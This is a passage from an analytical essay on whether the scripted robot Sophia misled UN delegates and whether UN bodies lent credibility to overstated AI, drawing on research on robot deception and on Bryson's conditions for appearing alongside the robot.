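Nothing shows that anyone at the UN meant to mislead the delegates. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) that a lack of intent does not settle whether deception took place. Their paper does not name Sophia, but its argument fits the case closely.

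The Sharkeys argue that a robot deceives people if its looks and behaviour make them believe that it understands or cares about them, whatever its makers intended. Writers such as Tom Sorell and Heather Draper disagree, holding that deception requires somebody to create a false belief on purpose. The Sharkeys focus instead on the person deceived, and compare the robot to two cases in which nobody intended the deception. Birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone because its markings resemble those of the inedible monarch, and some people with dementia come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby.

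They do not think all such deception is wrong. An audience that knows something about robotics can enjoy a show robot as it would a magician, while looking for the trick. They think deception becomes wrong when it harms individuals or society, for instance when people overestimate a robot and trust it with decisions it cannot make. The makers and sellers share the blame if they should have foreseen the harm.

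On this account, the company's good intentions do not excuse what happened in New York. The exchange encouraged the false belief that Sophia was working out its own answers, though nobody could have mistaken it for a human being, since the back of its head was transparent. The diplomats were not vulnerable in the way small children are, but most were probably not roboticists, and the published accounts gave them no hint that they were watching a performance. The company could foresee the effect, because Goertzel described it to The Verge a month later and welcomed part of it. UN staff who knew about the script could have foreseen it too.

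Harm is harder to show. Nobody has identified a decision that a UN body or a government made because of something Sophia said, although Noel Sharkey has argued in *Forbes* that show robots can mislead policymakers. By the Sharkeys' definition, even a doll can deceive, so "deception" no longer implies that anyone did anything wrong, and calling the UN exchange a deception is a milder charge than LeCun's "scam". Their definition still requires that somebody formed a false belief.

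### What people believed

No known study measured what the audiences in New York or Singapore believed about Sophia. Existing research covers other people in other settings.

For the experiment in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) built a robot that resembled Sophia, called it FI for "fake intelligence" and programmed everything it did. The 55 participants, 52 of them women, were aged 19 to 22. They first saw a presentation about the real Sophia. Each then watched FI play a police officer who had less than a minute to pick out a terrorist among six people. The only information was how many Facebook friends each person had and how often they posted. FI chose person C, who was average on both counts, so there was no reason to suspect C.

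More than 85 per cent of the participants agreed with the robot. When the researchers told them afterwards that the choice made no sense, they said FI must have known something beyond human reach. In an online version with 1,500 people and no robot, practically nobody picked C unprompted, but 35 per cent did after reading that an AI had chosen it.

So a scripted robot with Sophia's looks can win a surprising amount of trust from people who think it makes its own decisions. But the study does not show that the robot's body caused the trust. The laboratory test had no comparison group that heard the same advice from a human expert, and its participants were younger than many of the online participants. The researcher had also introduced FI as a real AI, and some students may have just gone along with the experiment. Klichowski acknowledges the poor gender balance and the lack of replication.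 The participants were also in a very different position from a diplomat listening to general remarks about food and energy.

A small pilot study with Sophia gives Goertzel's view some support. *Humanoid Robots as Agents of Human Consciousness Expansion* (2017) describes conversations between the robot and ten people about subjects such as awareness and meditation. According to Julia Mossbridge, one of the project's leaders, all ten called the robot "Sophia" or "she", including two who were uneasy about it. Most said they knew that it had no ulterior motives and was not judging them. That could mean they saw it as a kind listener, or that they understood it was a machine. The pronoun is weak evidence, since people who know how the robot works also call it "she".

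News readers are a much larger audience. *Threat or Trailblazer*, a thesis at Utrecht University, examined 111 English-language online articles about Sophia, using close reading and software that sorts texts into recurring topics. It found various topics in which the articles made the robot seem more competent than it was, and concluded that some news media were passing on the company's misleading marketing. This supports LeCun's complaint about the press, but the thesis did not examine what readers believed.

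It is also uncertain how much a warning would have helped. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tested whether 155 people could predict a robot's behaviour from what it could perceive. Explaining its perception to them did not clearly improve their predictions, but they gradually got better by watching it act. The experiments did not test whether people understood who writes a robot's lines, which is a simpler fact to grasp. Still, they suggest that delegates would have learned more from seeing the robot answer a few unplanned questions than from a note in the programme.

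## Did UN bodies lend credibility to an overstated AI?

Even if everyone watching in New York and Singapore had known it was a show, the UN's name would still have been on it. A company that can say its robot addressed the United Nations and holds a UN title has a credential that no talk show can give it, and people who were not there may take that credential as a judgement on the technology.

### Why UNDP wanted a robot

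According to Eco-Business, UNDP's regional director, Haoliang Xu, said in Singapore that UNDP chose Sophia because the robot embodied the spirit of innovation it was looking for, which meant "doing things differently from the past, taking risks, and being willing to fail". UNDP also hoped the robot would inspire new approaches to development.

UNDP had practical reasons to want to look innovative. In October 2017 Xu told Devex that Asian governments had become more capable, which called into question UNDP's traditional business of offering them funding and technical advice. That March, China Daily (2017) had carried an opinion piece in UNDP's voice that made a similar point about a region of increasingly middle-income countries. The piece described three years of experiments, in which UNDP had worked with the internet company Baidu on electronic waste in China, used DJI drones to collect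 data in the Maldives, and made a virtual reality film after the earthquake in Nepal.

The piece also mentions "a network of innovation champions", eight months before Sophia became one. The phrase seems to be an informal term for people who promoted new methods, so it does not contradict UNDP's later statement that Sophia was the first to hold the title.

Xu's principle suits a project like the drones, which can fail to collect usable data. An agency that never risks such a failure will not try much. But UNDP set no goal for Sophia specific enough to miss, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. The main risk was that Sophia would give people a wrong idea of AI, and Xu is not known to have mentioned it.

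### A famous robot and a dull subject

A better argument for inviting Sophia is that a robot attracts reporters, and some of them will also cover the human speakers. Few people otherwise read about a joint meeting of two UN bodies.

Some coverage of Sophia also reported on wider issues. Africanews (2017) reported on the exchange in New York and quoted Amina Mohammed asking how to make AI a force for good and leave no one behind. The agency story *AI 'good for the world'... says ultra-lifelike robot*, about Sophia's visit to Geneva in June 2017, quoted Salil Shetty, then head of Amnesty International, who called AI "a black box" and asked for checks and balances. In the version that The Local published, Shetty also warned that software for predicting crime in the United States could reinforce biases against some ethnic groups. Eco-Business mentioned the robot's lipstick in its headline, but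 it also reported a banker's estimate of a 3 trillion dollar financing gap in Southeast Asia.

The attention had a drawback, because it also publicised Hanson's views. In The Local, Hanson agreed with Shetty that AI needed guidelines, but wanted people to discuss them "before the technology has definitively and unambiguously awakened". Shetty was describing software that police forces already used, while Hanson was guessing about machines that might one day be conscious. A reader new to the subject could easily have given both concerns the same weight.

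Some of the attention also went to the wrong subject. Singapore's The New Paper wrote that Sophia "works for" UNDP, under a line about a goal of strengthening the global workforce with robots like it. No one has documented such a goal at UNDP.

Nobody seems to have compared coverage of these meetings with coverage of similar meetings without a robot. Sophia plausibly brought Mohammed's and Shetty's warnings to people who would otherwise have missed them. Eco-Business is a weaker example, since its readers follow sustainable business and would probably have read about the financing gap anyway.

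### The "political choreography" argument

The most developed criticism of Sophia's tour comes from two philosophers, Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh, in a 2020 article. Tampere University's *AI politics behind the Sophia robot's media performance* summarises their view that the tour was a "political choreography" that boosted the market for social robots, which are built to interact with people. They ask who gains from the performances, and leave aside whether the robot is intelligent or could be a citizen.

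Their account is roughly as follows. A government or another powerful host puts the robot on a prestigious stage, where its face, gestures and prepared dialogue make an attractive picture. News organisations report the event and people share the images, so far more people see the performance than were in the hall. After seeing the robot beside enough presidents and officials, many of them conclude that machines like it will soon be part of ordinary life. That belief helps companies raise money and makes it easier for governments to support the industry.

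The argument can hold even if nobody in this chain lies or thinks that the robot understands what it is saying, which makes it harder to answer than the charge of deception. Riccio's defence that Sophia is a work of art does not answer it, because a person can know that the robot is performing and still decide that a market is coming.

If the account is right, an appearance at the UN would lend Sophia unusual credibility. The UN has no robots to sell and is supposed to represent everyone, whereas everybody at a trade fair knows that the exhibitors want to sell something.

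Parviainen and Coeckelbergh mention the UN only in passing. Their main example is the investment forum in Riyadh where Saudi Arabia announced Sophia's citizenship. The link between performance and money was direct there, since the hosts wanted investment and investors were in the audience. It is less direct at the UN, where the audience was Second Committee delegates rather than investors. The article also interprets the performances without measuring their effect on investment or policy, so any such effect is an inference, even for Riyadh.

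Riccio gives some evidence for it from inside the company. He writes that Sophia's unexpected success in 2016 brought "an influx of investment" and that the robot became the company's "cash cow", earning US$30,000 to US$50,000 per appearance and US$200,000 to US$350,000 for a commercial. He also says the robot played an environmental activist at some events and a "sales or sponsor proxy" at others, which fits the word "choreography".

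So fame did bring Hanson Robotics money, but it is hard to blame the UN for this because the success that Riccio describes began the year before the New York meeting. Investment in one company also doesn't show that the whole market grew. By the time the UN became involved, Sophia had plenty of other hosts. Riccio lists UNDP with Mastercard, Audi and NASDAQ among the organisations that associated themselves with the robot, and does not say whether UNDP paid. In July 2018 Sophia appeared with Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, at the filming of a televised press conference. All this makes it very difficult to isolate the UN's contribution to the robot's reputation.

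### What UN bodies published about the robot

The UN's own publications are better evidence than a theory about markets, because they show what UN bodies chose to repeat.

In its November 2017 release, UNDP repeated Hanson's claims about "super-intelligent machines". A month earlier, UN News (2017) had called Sophia the company's "latest and most advanced robot". That may have been accurate, but UN News did not explain that one small company's most advanced robot is little indication of the state of AI.

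In September 2018, the magazine of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, published an interview with Hanson Robotics. The company told WIPO (2018) that the world needed "a super internet of AI" to help all sentient beings, including "new kinds of sentient beings", and that this would form the backbone of the century's economy. When the interviewer asked what superintelligence meant, the company's answer mentioned "super-genius machines".

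UNESCO's education bureau went further and printed the forecast as the robot's own opinion. When Marope (2021) asked whether the future of education had arrived, the robot replied, "The singularity is near, in case you haven't heard." The singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow. The prediction is contested, but Hanson, the bureau's business partner, believes in it. Riccio writes that one of the writing team's two objectives was to present Sophia as an expression of the coming singularity.

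Readers expect an interview to contain other people's opinions, which partly excuses WIPO and perhaps the bureau. UNDP does not have that excuse for what happened in Viet Nam, because it was speaking for itself.

On 13 July 2018 Sophia addressed a summit on new industrial technology that Viet Nam's government and the Communist Party's economic commission organised with UNDP and a private company. The prime minister, Nguyen Xuan Phuc, took part. According to UNDP's *Sophia the Robot in Viet Nam* (2018), its country director, Caitlin Wiesen, introduced the robot by saying, "Artificial intelligence such as Sophia is increasingly becoming part of our lives". Sophia then told the audience that the government was "on the right track" and that Viet Nam could reach the Sustainable Development Goals even faster by adopting technology cleverly. Afterwards it answered questions from the media alongside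 Wiesen and a senior party official.

Wiesen also made a sensible case for retraining workers and giving them new forms of social protection as automation spreads. But a UN official had presented a show robot to a country's leaders as an example of the AI changing their economy. The AI doing so in 2018 had no face and mostly sorted, predicted and recommended things. Sharma and Cianciolo had warned about exactly this confusion in *Fortune* nine months earlier.

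The timing makes this worse, because LeCun had attacked the robot in January and Goertzel had publicly described its scripts and chatbot, yet UNDP mentions neither in its July account of the summit. UNDP says Sophia uses voice and face recognition "combined with artificial intelligence" to carry on conversations, and credits "breakthrough" technologies developed by Hanson. It also doesn't say who came up with the line that the government was on the right track. If a writer at Hanson Robotics, a UNDP officer or one of the hosts suggested it, the audience had good reason to want to know.

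UNDP added that, according to Hanson, Sophia was designed to be a suitable companion for old people in nursing homes and for sick children. Sharkey and Sharkey single out very similar uses as risky. They fear that relatives and staff may visit a lonely person less if a robot seems to be meeting the need for company, and that education authorities short of teachers may give robots decisions they cannot make. They propose banning such uses by default until the maker shows evidence of a benefit. UNDP honestly attributed the claim to Hanson but gave no evidence for it, and a health official could still have taken it more seriously because it appeared on a UN website.

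### The UN as a line in a biography

People writing about the company or selling the robot's time soon found the UN connection useful. In December 2017, Fortune (2017) introduced the company by saying that its robot had addressed the United Nations and become a Saudi citizen, in an article reporting Hanson's warning that people must get "smarter" and "wiser" about the dangers of technology.

The booking agency London Speaker Bureau Asia lists a speech to the UN General Assembly among Sophia's achievements. In the next sentence, it claims that the robot "possesses superhuman intelligence" and understands the nuances of language. This is absurd for the robot of 2017, which could lose track partway through a long sentence. The bureau does not say that the UN confirmed this claim, but a customer who knows nothing about robots can judge it only by the list of famous hosts.

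Other biographies make milder claims. The one from RSA Conference, which runs cybersecurity events, mentions the UNDP title and says the robot can "hold natural conversations with people". A 2023 biography from Rhodes House in Oxford also mentions the title and uses nearly the same phrase about conversation. It refers to "our dreams for the future of AI", wording that Hanson Robotics also uses, so the text very probably came from the company.

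Sophia's media fame and its UN connections came to serve as credentials for each other. In 2017, UN News noted that Sophia was already a media sensation. The media and speaker bureaus then cited the UN. In 2023, UN News introduced Sophia as "already quite famous", citing its UNDP role, its television appearances and a speech at UN headquarters.

UNDP could not check every speaker biography, but it could have given the title an end date or required anyone using it to say that people write the robot's speeches. No such conditions have surfaced. It is also unknown whether the title brought Hanson Robotics any bookings or raised its fee, though companies usually advertise an honour only if they think it has some value.

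### Critics of the robot and critics of the UN

Most of the well-known critics were not talking about the UN. LeCun attacked the company and Business Insider. Sharma and Cianciolo objected to anyone giving AI a human form. Parviainen and Coeckelbergh concentrated on Saudi Arabia.

Noel Sharkey came closer in November 2018, when he warned in *Forbes* of show robots misleading policymakers. The warning applies to the UN, where many policymakers work. In their later paper, the two Sharkeys raise the problem with show robots only in a footnote, where they mention "general and harmful overestimation of the technology".

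The charge that UN bodies lent credibility to an overstated AI is therefore largely an inference from arguments about other hosts. The inference is reasonable, and the Viet Nam summit supports it better than anything the critics cited. The critics' focus on other hosts helps to explain why no public reply from UNDP or the organisers of the New York meeting has come to light. A UN spokesman had to answer reporters after the 2016 protests against Wonder Woman, but nobody organised a petition against Sophia.

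### Conditions for sharing a stage

The World AI Show, a conference in Mauritius, invited Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies the ethics of AI, and then announced Sophia as if the robot were a human speaker. *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (Bryson, 2018) includes two letters Bryson wrote to the organisers. In the first, Bryson refused to take part if they claimed that a robot was giving a keynote speech, and added, "I cannot support this kind of fraud."

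The organisers answered at length that the meeting mattered for Africa. Bryson replied that joining "a charade that deceives them about who actually controls technology" would not help African farmers, and set two conditions. The organisers had to make clear that the robot was reading a speech someone else had prepared, and say who. One of the robot's programmers also had to sit on the panel and answer questions.

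Bryson could not travel to the World AI Show, but heard afterwards that the organisers had told the audience that Sophia's keynote was completely scripted. Bryson later appeared with Sophia at a banking event whose organisers also admitted the scripting. Disclosure was therefore easy, and it did not stop either event from using the robot. The World AI Show made its disclosure a year after the New York meeting, whose published accounts had not mentioned any scripting.

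It is less clear whether the organisers in Mauritius fully met the first condition. Bryson reports that they disclosed the script, but does not say whether they named its author. The author matters most at a UN event, because delegates who know only that a speech is scripted can tell that the robot did not think of it, but not that the company wrote it and whose interests it may serve. Hanson was on the New York panel, so delegates could question the robot's maker, but they could not ask about the script because nobody had mentioned it.

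In 2018 Bryson was already uneasy about critics who dismissed robots as puppets, because the comparison becomes less accurate as AI improves. No one scripts the lines of a program that composes its own sentences, but people still build it, choose its instructions and are responsible for what it does. Their role became the issue with Diella, an AI system that Albania presents as a government minister.

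In late 2025 organisers invited Bryson to join a panel with Diella at a conference in Vienna for International Anti-Corruption Day. Bryson objected that a meeting about corruption was giving a platform to "regulatory capture and evasion", and that no one had said who was programming the system or whose wishes it represented. In a second letter, Bryson promised to ask on stage how the "minister" was built, how its decisions were logged and who was responsible for them. Bryson also argued against treating a machine as an office-holder, citing the recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, a UN agency. Albania has signed up to the recommendation, which Bryson reads as ruling out legal personality for AI systems.

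On 9 December the organisers wrote that the AI minister would not be on the panel and that they had chosen "in-person interventions". Bryson counts this as a positive outcome. The organisers did not say in their reply that the letters caused the change, though the letters had arrived only days before. Removing Diella also meant that nobody got to put the questions to its makers, which would have been more useful.

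UNDP had meanwhile appointed another artificial champion. On 19 May 2025 its Asia-Pacific arm introduced Una, a computer-generated young woman in a white T-shirt with UN and Japanese logos, as its Environment Champion. Una's job, much clearer than Sophia's, was to publicise the Pacific Green Transformation Project, which UNDP and the Japanese government began in 2023 to expand clean energy in Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Timor-Leste and Vanuatu. UNDP planned short documentary videos, appearances as a hologram and a website where people could talk to Una.

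UNDP was also more open about what Una was. It called Una an "AI being character", and the word "character" made clear that Una was invented, so readers of the announcement would not think UNDP had found an independent mind to support its project. Sophia's appointment had come with far more talk about what the machine could do.

In other ways UNDP told the public less than before. In 2017 the public knew that Hanson Robotics had built Sophia. The announcement of Una names the project, its funder and two press officers, but not who built Una, who writes its script or what software produces the replies on the website. It quotes Una as "speaking from her AI platform" about a mission to bring the "voices and stories" of Pacific islanders to the world. Somebody wrote that sentence or the instructions that led to it, and an islander who disagrees with how Una tells the story would need to know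 whom to complain to.
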